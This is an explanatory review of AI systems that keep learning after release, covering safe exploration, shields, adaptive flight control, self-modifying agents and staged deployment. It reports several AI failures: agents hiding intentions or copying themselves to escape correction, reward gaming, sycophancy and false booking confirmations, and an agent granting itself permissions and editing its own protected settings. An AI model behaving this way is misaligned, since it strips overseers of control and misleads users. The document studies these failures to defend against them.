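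Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks, with hours between replies, so feedback will be rarer, though users will be judging a finished piece of work each time. Rarer feedback also gives a new hack more time to do damage before anyone objects.

Composer is a cautious example of never-ending learning. Each version stays fixed until a new one passes Cursor's tests and replaces it, and the company pools data from many users before each update. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed says this pooling is how Cursor avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new wipes out what a network knew before. A model that updates all its weights after a single example, he says, damages its earlier knowledge. A personal agent that learns from one user has no such pool. Sutton calls the problem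 "totally curable", with a separate step size for each weight and a steady supply of fresh, randomly initialised units. He and Javed have not yet shown this, but hope to over the next couple of years.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton (2025) predict that agents will learn mainly from their own actions, over years, and so go beyond what people know. A health agent might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to the results. Investors take the idea seriously, and Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton has founded Oak Lab to build AI that learns in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

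Silver and Sutton want to replace raters' opinions with "grounded rewards," which come from measured consequences. A rater who judges a plan in advance cannot reward a good idea they don't appreciate, but measurements such as exam results or a patient's heart rate can still show its benefit. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

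No single measurement captures what a person wants, so one proposal is for the system to learn at two levels. A neural network turns the user's goal into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to raise that reward, while the network gradually adjusts how it combines the measurements based on the user's satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that keep learning during deployment. Such an agent can work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that it is upsetting people and stop. People can correct a bad reward before it does great harm. And because physical trials take time, the need for real experience may slow AI self-improvement. The last point is sound for drug trials, but it does little to limit learning in mathematics or software, where AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs.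 Silver and Sutton also admit that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene, which weakens the claim that people will correct a bad reward in time.

### When correction comes in time

*Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains more precisely when it is enough to correct errors as they appear. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. The system may then behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but this does little harm because its operator keeps training it on the decisions that actually arise. The operator therefore doesn't have to anticipate every tricky case before release.

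Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of steps before training catches up with a decision, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρ*k*√*T*.

If *k* is 100, the average loss per decision, ignoring constant factors, is at most 10% of ρ over a million decisions and 1% over 100 million. Standard theory gives this kind of bound when the error measure is convex (bowl-shaped). The error measure for neural networks isn't convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold.

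The product ρ*k* is the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it. If one decision can kill someone or destroy a company's only copy of its records, ρ is about as large as everything at stake and the limit guarantees nothing, as one would expect from the theorems on irreversible errors. The argument fits Tab well, but it fits a personal agent with access to payments only if approvals or spending limits reduce ρ. An operator can also reduce *k* by retraining faster, but that leaves less time to test each version.

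Christiano adds that AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training quickly. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would eventually break this condition. Today, if an agent does something unwanted, its programmers turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes argues that an agent good enough at planning would foresee this and hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, and that by then it would be too late to correct the reward.

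He says explicitly that this does not describe today's language models, so his objection applies much more to the long-term vision than to Composer. He also gives an example that requires less foresight, in which an agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker. This resembles the broken tool call, and users could correct it if they noticed.

More training corrects only what the feedback signal marks as an error, so it does not fix a bad objective, even when the stakes are low. Christiano chose the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which he did not regard as solved. He warns that even where every decision is small, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand.

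### What counts as a trusted signal

Behdin and colleagues limit their position to settings with a trustworthy feedback signal. This is a large concession, because an operator whose agent reads strangers' email may have no such signal, and then their argument doesn't support letting the system learn. Dupoux and colleagues, who also want AI to learn after release, say that well-specified rewards are rarely available in natural settings.

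Behdin and colleagues count click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. A click accurately records what a person did, but it may be a poor guide to what the operator wants. Operators therefore can't rely on checking the data's accuracy alone, though that is easier than checking whether the data reflect their goals. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, for example, were genuine.

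Lyft nearly passes both tests, because a completed trip is easy to verify and is most of what riders, drivers and the company want. People who favor caution have little reason to object to learning there. The disagreement is mainly about systems like Composer, whose feedback is informative but can be gamed.

Behdin and colleagues also reject the idea that a fixed system is safer. They argue that as the world changes, a fixed system either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. There is clinical evidence that models do degrade over time. This is a good reason to update a fixed system, but having a person step in to test an update is a safeguard as well as a risk.

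They recommend that operators monitor the system constantly and keep a fallback policy to switch to if the learner misbehaves. The pendulum example suggests a problem with the fallback, though. A policy saved at launch and never updated has not learned to deal with the rust, so an operator would have to keep updating and retesting it.

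## Letting the system learn only within fixed constraints

The fallback policy that Behdin and colleagues recommend is one way to limit a system that keeps learning. Constrained learning goes further by limiting in advance what the system can do and how it can change. Engineers have worked on this since the 1950s and have proved some strong guarantees. Each guarantee depends on prior knowledge, such as how the surroundings respond to an action. In an uncontrolled environment, that knowledge can be wrong or go out of date.

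### A budget for failures

The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal, which measures harm, to the usual problem of learning from reward. The learner looks for the policy π with

the highest expected reward J_r(π), subject to expected cost J_c(π) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a budget that the operator sets. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that this separation prevents reward hacking, because no amount of reward can pay for going over budget. That holds only if the cost signal records the harm. A budget for broken code, for example, would not have limited Composer's needless questions.

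Suppose that an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A pays 10 points and fails 5% of the time. Option B pays 6 and fails 1% of the time. The operator will accept a failure rate of 2%. If the agent picks A for a share *x* of its choices, its failure rate is

0.05*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.04*x*,

which reaches the limit at *x* = 0.25. The best permitted policy therefore uses A a quarter of the time and earns 7 points on average.

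| Policy | Average pay | Failure rate | Failure rate if B gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 5% | 5% |
| A for a quarter of choices | 7 | 2% | 2.75% |
| Always B | 6 | 1% | 2% |

Many learning algorithms look for such a policy by adding a penalty for failure. They maximise reward − λ(cost − *d*), where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 100, A is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points and B is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the agent can choose either or mix them. The multiplier also shows how much more reward a looser limit would allow. Here, raising the limit by one percentage point would let the agent earn one more point per choice.

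The learner has to find the right penalty for failures, λ, as it goes. If λ starts at zero and rises after each choice by ten times the excess failure rate, the agent picks A for its first 334 choices. The expected number of failures over those choices is about 17, while the limit allows fewer than 7. This method can therefore break the limit for a while before it finds an acceptable policy, which would be fine for Tab's code suggestions but not for surgery.

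The last column of the table shows what happens if B's failure rate rises to 2%, perhaps because a supplier has changed a part. With the same policy, the agent now fails 2.75% of the time, which breaks the limit. It could comply only by choosing B every time. The change is also hard to notice, since it takes about 1,400 choices for the excess to reach twice its standard error.

An average limit gives little protection against irreversible errors, because small risks add up over many choices. If a single failure is unacceptable, the limit *d* has to be close to zero, and the agent then has almost no failures to learn from.

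### Staying within the budget during learning

Wendl and colleagues want the limit to hold from the start. Their algorithm, SOOPER, relies on a cautious policy that engineers have already prepared from past data or in a simulator:

1. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Before each action, it adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it takes the action and the cautious policy handles everything afterwards.
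3. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action.
4. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses instead.

If an agent has a budget of 10 and has used 6, it may take an action forecast to use 3 more. In an unfamiliar place, greater uncertainty might raise that forecast to 5, which would exceed the budget, so the cautious policy would take over.

The agent does its riskier exploring inside the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent is credited only with a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. The agent therefore learns to look for ways to get more reward without triggering the takeover.

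Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode of learning stays within the budget. SOOPER also beat rival methods on safety and performance in standard benchmarks, and the researchers ran it on real hardware. The cautious policy serves much the same purpose as a mentor, but because it is software, it can respond immediately.

The proof applies only if the engineers know in advance how sharply costs and the behaviour of the surroundings can change from one situation to the next, their uncertainty estimates are wide enough to contain the truth, and the cautious policy is safe in every world they consider plausible at the outset. The agent must also return to a starting state after each episode, which operators in open environments often cannot arrange.

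### Shields

A shield is a checker that lets a learning system take an action only if that action is permitted in the current situation. Otherwise, the system has to choose another, such as the permitted action it rates highest.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds a shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule. It calculates the risk of every action in every state, then removes those above a threshold from the agent's choices. In a small grid world with lava, the researchers compared agents shielded at thresholds of 1% and 0.1% with an unshielded agent. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training, a danger that would not have been visible from its score alone.

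Shields partly address the worry that test results go out of date as a system learns. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield is separate from the learning rule and filters whatever the learner proposes. The learner can change completely without affecting the guarantee, which depends on the shield and its model of the world. This is a large gain when the model is good, as it can be for a grid world, which has few enough states for a computer to examine them all. Nobody has a model of everything that might follow from sending an email.

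Engineers can instead try to learn the shield from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield as new data arrive, but the system gets no data on actions the shield always blocks. This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, so the researchers have to consider exploring beyond what the shield allows.

The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis* uses one set of data to expand the actions a shield allows and another to certify the result. If it used the same data for both, a lucky run of safe outcomes could lead it to allow more actions and also appear to confirm that they are safe. The method still has to start from a shield that is already safe.

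### Expanding a safe set step by step

A system that knows only a small safe area can explore outwards from it. For example, if a planetary rover measures a hazard score of 4, any score above 10 is unsafe, and the score can rise by at most 2 per metre, then everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover can drive to the edge of that circle, measure again and extend the safe area from there.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for robots whose movements are partly random. Its program predicts the hazard in places the robot has not visited, with a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as measurements accumulate. A place joins the safe set only if it is safe, the robot can get back from it, and the robot can reach it without risking a slide into danger on the way. Earlier methods largely ignored the randomness of movement, so a rover could skid out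 of the safe set even though its plan was sound.

Shinde and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm that handled unfamiliar objects. They assume that the robot always knows its exact state and how likely each result of a movement is. The robot must also start in an area where some safe action is always available, and the engineers must know how quickly danger can increase with distance. If the hazard can actually rise by 5 per metre, faster than the engineers assumed, it could reach 19 at a spot 3 metres from the rover, yet the rover would have treated that spot as safe.

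In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how large a safe set can become. They note that hand-written safety rules are usually so strict that the system has too little room to do its job. In their method, data from inside the safe set improve the model, and the better model allows a larger set. The process stops when neither can improve the other. On classic control tasks, it reached that point within a few rounds, with no safety violations.

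They also prove that such a set can grow only if data from inside it provide information about the world outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. Plaut and colleagues need a similar assumption for their agents that ask for help. This assumption is reasonable for slopes and temperatures but often false for software, where one wrong character in a file path can make a routine clean-up delete a company's records. Designers of personal agents would first need a measure of similarity that puts the correct command and the mistyped one far apart.

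### The X-15 accident

Aircraft designers faced these problems decades before language models existed. A flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot has asked for, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain determines how strongly the controller responds. If the gain is too low, the aircraft is sluggish, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates.

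The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew above 350,000 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against. They became powerful again as it descended, so no single control gain was ideal. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller, fitted to one of the three aircraft, that adjusted its own gain. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then used the size of the oscillation to hold the gain near that point.

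The adaptive controller flew 65 times. It kept the aircraft's response nearly the same across very different conditions, and its designers did not need precise aerodynamic data beforehand. The conventional controllers in the other two aircraft did about as well in thick air, but NASA considered the adaptive one better for flights out of the atmosphere.

However, its feedback signal could be unreliable. Electrical noise sometimes looked like oscillation and drove the gain too low. Large commands from the pilot could overload the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Both times the pitch gain was at its upper limit, which was far too high for the surrounding air. The designers had set a single limit that could not suit both thin and thick air.

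*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the fatal flight of 15 November 1967 from the flight records. A minute after launch, sparking in the motor of a scientific experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, had trouble with his instruments and controls, and the aircraft later went into a spin. After three turns it came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

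Barshi and colleagues blame the adaptive controller for the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft, but not for the whole accident. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for flight conditions, and ground staff let the mission continue despite clear signs of malfunction. Disengaging the adaptive controller would probably have prevented the oscillation, but Adams, under an extremely heavy workload, seems to have forgotten to do it. Operators who rely on an off switch should therefore consider whether anyone will have time to use it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called the accident the only one in aerospace in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control had lost its crew.

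### Why self-tuning controllers became unstable

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several kinds of self-tuning controller were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the proofs depended on assumptions that physical machines do not meet. Every machine has fast vibrations that its designers leave out of their model, and small disturbances, such as electrical hum, that they cannot remove.

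The controllers they studied adjust each parameter at a rate proportional to

measured signal × error.

Suppose that a hum of frequency ω gets into both, so that each contains sin(ω*t*). Their product is

sin²(ω*t*) = ½ − ½cos(2ω*t*).

The second term averages out over time but the first does not, so the parameter keeps drifting for as long as the hum lasts, by an average of half a unit per unit of time in this example. The controller keeps adapting to an error that no setting can remove. Eventually the gain can become high enough to set off vibrations that the model leaves out, and the aircraft or machine goes out of control.

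This kind of disturbance does not destabilize an ordinary linear controller with fixed settings. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. Their result started a long argument among control engineers. When a journal published the 1985 version, an editor added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in the field, because of the discussion and research the result had prompted.

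Engineers responded by limiting adaptation. They can keep each parameter within a fixed range, or pause adaptation whenever the error is small enough to be noise. If hum causes errors of up to 0.1, for example, the controller adapts only to larger ones. The first remedy requires engineers to choose in advance a range that is safe throughout, and the second requires them to estimate the largest likely disturbance. If the hum doubles, the drift can begin again. According to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), modifications to counteract instability followed the work of Rohrs and colleagues, and adaptive control later became common in industry.

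Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) re-examined the X-15 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, using a controller based on modern stability theory. The controller accounts for control surfaces that have reached their limits, as the X-15's did.

### Bounded adaptation in NASA's moon rocket

NASA used adaptive control again in the Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis moon missions. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers kept a conventional controller and limited the adaptive part to multiplying its commands. The multiplier rises if the rocket responds sluggishly and falls if the controls start to excite vibrations. In the early design, it had to stay between 0.5 and 2. Another term constantly pulls it back towards 1, the setting at which the conventional controller works alone.

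This part of the design drew on the X-15, whose controller kept raising its gain until oscillation began, even on a normal flight. NASA's engineers instead wanted the new controller to do almost nothing unless something went wrong, a principle they summed up as "do no harm". They also kept the ability to turn the controller off.

Engineers tested the adaptive controller for years before launch. An F/A-18 jet flew 95 trajectories that imitated the rocket's ascent, and in other tests the controller suppressed a vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable. On the first Artemis flight, in November 2022, the multiplier that the controller adjusts mostly stayed within 10% of 1. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part did no harm, but it shows little about how well that part would rescue a failing rocket, because there was little to correct.

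The approach is hard to copy in a system such as Composer. Aerospace engineers know what doubling a controller's response does, and they can test the extremes. An operator could keep every weight in a language model within 10% of its released value, but nobody knows which behaviours that range contains. The useful part of the example is the return to a tested baseline, which gradually removes any change that does not repeatedly prove useful.

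### Absolute prohibitions

All the methods so far need some estimate of risk. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington instead proposes banning a few actions, however valuable their results might seem. He argues that if an AI system's goals favour killing millions of people, either its makers really want that or the system has gone wrong. The second explanation is far more likely, so a ban will almost always improve the system's behaviour.

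Such a ban would also make exploration safer, and a system would lose almost nothing by never trying mass killing. Building the ban in should protect the system from learning that behaviour from bad data, the kind of problem Barrington sees in Microsoft's chatbot Tay. He leaves open how best to train such a rule into a system.

Tiny risks create a difficulty for any absolute rule. Driving to a shop carries a very small risk of killing someone. A ban on every such risk would stop the system from driving at all, while a ban on certain killing alone would permit enormous gambles. Barrington's answer is to calculate the expected violation and round it. Suppose the system rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.001:

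- A drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the system may weigh it against the benefits.
- An action with the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 100, so the ban applies.

This is better than ignoring all small probabilities, which would treat the two actions alike. But a system could still split one forbidden risk into many permitted ones. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone rounds to zero, yet 10,000 such actions would kill one person on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the system uses up its allowance of risk. But if the allowance never renews, a system that runs for years eventually has to refuse ordinary tasks such as driving. If the allowance renews every day, the total risk grows without limit. Thousands of copies would also need to share one allowance.

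In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If an empty chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her. Barrington assumes that a 1% risk of killing one person is small enough to treat as zero, so Ronnie should fire to protect the others. Yet if he checked the chamber, he should refuse to fire whatever he found. Barrington accepts this and explains why it makes sense for someone who follows absolute duties. It still creates a bad incentive for an AI system, because a system with the goal of saving more lives would do better by not checking.

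A fixed rule may be badly worded or forbid too much. Barrington acknowledges that a badly worded ban on killing might lead a system to make people so miserable that they killed themselves. He also suggests an absolute ban on discrimination, perhaps covering any act whose expected value depends on a person's group, such as gender. Taken literally, that ban would stop a health service from inviting women for cervical screening. A large enough benefit could outweigh an ordinary penalty applied by mistake, but an absolute rule is meant to allow no such exception. His claim that a ban sacrifices little is convincing for mass killing but much weaker for rules about everyday conduct.

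Barrington proposes building such a system from two parts, a maximiser that suggests actions and a vetoer that blocks unacceptable risks. This design is a shield whose checker is trained instead of verified. He expects the maximiser to learn not to suggest what the vetoer will block. But it could also learn which harmful suggestions the vetoer misses, and continued learning would give it more time to find them.

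### What a language-model agent may change in itself

Language-model agents pose a problem that the X-15's designers did not have, because an agent's limits are often stored in a file it can edit. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, describe an agent that a user asked to create a file in a folder where it had no write permission. The agent gave itself permission, which the user had not asked it to do, and created the file.

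They then tested how often this happens in Dispach, the software that ran the agent. Dispach has a tool that lets an agent change its own settings. Some settings add abilities, such as a schedule, and others set limits, such as which folders the agent can write in or who can message it. Half of the relevant requests named a protected setting, and the rest only described a goal, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed a protected setting.

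| Protection | Requests that described a goal | Requests that named the setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions that list the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions that describe the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Software check when the agent saves a change | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Written instructions worked only when the request used similar words. Giving the model both sets of instructions helped, but it still changed a protected setting on 4 of 36 requests. The software check blocked every protected change, as its code guarantees. With the check in place, agents using the two main models tried to make such a change in 65 of 167 cases, so the check was stopping real attempts. Hossain and Mahmud contrast this with an earlier safety test of their own software, in which no attack succeeded but the model never attempted a harmful action.

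The check covers only one way of changing the settings. An agent with access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can edit the settings file directly. The rules also let an agent turn on a shell for itself, because they count that as a new ability, not a wider limit. An operator who wants the guarantee has to deny the agent a shell, which would rule out much of the work coding agents do.

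Other designs hold different parts of the system constant. The self-improving agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can rewrite their prompts, tools and memory, as well as the component that makes the improvements. They cannot change the underlying language model, the test tasks or the scoring program, partly to prevent them from cheating on the scoring. The researchers suggest letting future systems modify their own evaluation, which would remove one of the main protections against reward hacking.

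In *PACE* (2026), a small language model with fixed weights proposes changes to its own prompts and code, and the software discards any that touch a protected part. Code changes must also outperform the current version by a set margin in a test before they take effect. The test catches changes that make the agent worse at its task, but a change that makes it better at the task and less safe could pass.

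*Ouroboros* (2026) relies partly on a written constitution whose core principles the agent may not delete. Several models review each change to the agent's code, and the operator must always be able to stop every process at once with a command. Given the results with Dispach, the written principles look like the weakest of these protections and the stop command the strongest, provided that ordinary code outside the agent's reach enforces it.

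*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) similarly lets adaptation change what a system attempts, but has an outside authority decide which attempts go ahead. One of Shkolnikov's simulations suggests why. Simple controllers steered a simulated bacterium, and those that kept it near food lasted longer. Selection favoured a constant backward push, which froze the bacterium's heading and kept it close enough to the food, rather than the sensor-based steering he had expected. Restricting only the use of the sensors would not have prevented this solution. The simulation did not test the outside authority.

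Changes to how an agent learns may need the strictest limits. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent is free to enlarge or reshape its own learning machinery, it could reach a state where people can still correct it, but a limited number of corrections would fix little beyond the examples given. The argument is theoretical, but it gives operators a reason to protect the learning rule as well as the permissions.

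In practice, operators can constrain a system's learning only as far as they can see what it changes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it reaches deeper than the people overseeing it can observe. Operators can compare two versions of a prompt line by line and reject a sentence, but a change to a model's weights is hard to interpret without running the new version and watching what it does.

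## Deploying in stages

Even an operator who can inspect every change to a system has to decide how many people will get the next version, and how soon. In a staged deployment, the operator makes both decisions step by step, as evidence comes in. Software companies have released ordinary updates this way for years, but it is harder with an adaptive system because the version that passed one stage may no longer be running at the next.

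### Three things an operator can stage

Suppose an online retailer has an assistant that answers customers' emails, issues refunds and learns when staff correct it. The retailer can limit who deals with the assistant, starting with its own staff, then 1% of customers, then all of them. It can limit what the assistant may do, first letting it draft replies for a person to send, then send them itself, then issue refunds of up to $20. It can also limit how freely the assistant may change. At first the assistant might only propose changes to its instructions, which staff accept or reject. Later it might rewrite its standard replies without approval, and later still its rules for refunds.

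Some products already let customers deploy in stages. A dot's user can give it access to one tool at a time, and a business that uses Anthropic's dreaming can review each change to an agent's memory at first and stop later.

An operator learns most by widening one limit at a time. If bad refunds jump in the week that the assistant gets ten times as many customers and also starts editing its refund rules, the operator cannot easily tell which change caused the increase.

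### One update, from shadow running to rollback

If the retailer retrains its assistant on a month of corrections, it might begin with shadow running, in which the new version receives the same emails as the current one and the software records its replies without sending them. Staff can then look for crashes, slow answers and refunds that the current version would have refused. The unsent replies can't harm customers, but customers can't react to them either, so the trial soon stops showing how longer exchanges would go. For example, if only the new version would have asked for a photo of the broken chair, no photo arrives, and its next step goes untested. A system that learns during use also gains little from shadow running, since no customer responds to its replies.

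Next, the retailer lets the new version answer 1% of customers, chosen at random. This shows whether people misunderstand, write again, complain or try to cheat. The other 99% still get the old version, for comparison. A postal strike would raise complaint rates in both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from the update.

If the retailer updates the system often and accepts any version that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, accuracy can fall by five percentage points over ten updates. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the decline.

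If the results look good, the retailer might expand to 10% of customers, then half, then all. A wider release exposes the assistant to rarer problems and more unusual customers. It also brings effects that depend on how many customers have the assistant. For example, a trick for getting refunds becomes worth sharing once it works on everyone's assistant.

Rollback, or going back to a saved version, restores the weights but does not reverse refunds already paid. If the assistant saved notes while the faulty version was running, nobody has tested the old weights with those notes. The retailer also has to find the training data that the faulty version produced, or the next round of retraining may bring the fault back.

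Small stages prevent fewer failures than they seem to, because they reduce only the failures that accumulate while people investigate, not the ones that prompt the investigation. Suppose a retailer's assistant answers a million emails a day and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong. Full release produces 1,000 failures a day, and a 1% stage produces 10. If the retailer takes three days to recognise the fault and reverse it, roughly what OpenAI needed with GPT-4o, the totals are 3,000 and 30. But if nobody investigates until ten customers have complained, those ten suffer whatever the size of the stage, and a smaller stage just takes longer to produce ten complaints.

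### What a clean record shows

If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, an operator can therefore say only that the failure rate is below 1%. For the retailer, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

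| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 sessions show at least one failure | Clean sessions needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

Now suppose that a new version arrives every five hours, as Composer's can, and that the operator monitors 1,000 sessions of each. If none of those sessions fails, the operator can conclude that the version fails less than 0.3% of the time, but by then the next version is ready. Pooling results across versions gives a tighter bound on their average failure rate, but not on the newest version's. Thirty versions in a row without a failure, released over about six days, would supply 30,000 sessions and show that the average failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. But one version that fails 0.3% of the time and 29 that never fail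 would also average 1 in 10,000. The newest version could be the one that fails, and only its own 1,000 sessions are evidence against that.

Comparing two versions takes even more data. An operator needs about 13,800 sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. With 1,000 sessions of each, the operator is unlikely to detect a rise much smaller than a doubling. If a new version arrives every five hours, false alarms at that threshold would also hold back one or two harmless versions a week, and staff who keep seeing harmless versions fail the test may start approving versions that fail it.

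The same arithmetic applies to a system's freedom to change, except that each update counts as a single trial. If staff review 300 proposed updates and find nothing wrong, they can conclude that fewer than 1% of such updates are bad, provided that they would recognise a bad one and that the updates keep coming from the same process. If the system proposes an update every five hours, the review takes two months. If the operator then lets the system update itself, a rate just under 1% would still mean a bad update about every three weeks. Thousands of clean sessions under one version provide very little evidence about this rate, because they all test a single update.

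### Harms that are hidden, delayed or spread between users

The rule of 3/*n* accounts only for failures that somebody notices. If monitoring catches half of them, 1,000 clean sessions rule out failure rates above 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it catches none, the operator learns nothing about the failure rate from the number of clean sessions. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, every session with a false booking confirmation could have looked clean.

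Sessions must also be independent. If the failure depends on who is asking, a thousand sessions from 50 people may be closer to 50 trials than to 1,000. Seeing no failures among 50 users shows only that the system fails fewer than about 6% of users. In the same experiment, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. A trial with 50 people would have a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that small.

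Delayed harms are hard to trace to a particular version. If a harm takes 30 days to appear and a new version arrives every five hours, the operator will have released 144 more versions before seeing the first evidence of it. Most affected customers will have dealt with several versions by then, so the operator can't readily tell which one to withdraw, or whether later versions have the same fault.

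Some harms fall on people outside the trial. Suppose that half of the retailer's delivery slots are convenient, and a new version of the assistant learns to book them early. In a trial with 1% of customers, 90% of those customers might get a convenient slot. The rate for everyone else would drop from 50% to 49.6%, which nobody would notice. The trial would look like a success, but once every customer had the new version, the rate would be 50% again, because the number of convenient slots wouldn't have changed. Lyft avoided this kind of mistake by switching its matching method for whole regions at a time.

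### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have thought longer than most about products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer normally has to apply again to make a significant change.

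A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes when it first applies. The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make. For each one, it describes what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and monitor the results. It also assesses the risks of each change and of all of them together. If a change is on the list and the new version passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking again.

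The FDA worked through a hypothetical case in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). An imaging system highlights possible cancers, and the manufacturer's plan allows retraining for speed as long as sensitivity (the share of real cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly passes over) stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system. The plan doesn't cover that change, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application for it.

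A real example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the software's plan. The developers tested the update only on patients who were not in the training data. Before release, the protocol required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and to do no worse than the previous version across subgroups of patients.

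In effect, the regulator approves a process for producing versions instead of a single version. To guard against the slow decline that the retailer risked, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will compare an update with earlier versions, including the original. It also asks how they will stop repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results, which is a serious risk for anyone who tests a new version several times a day.

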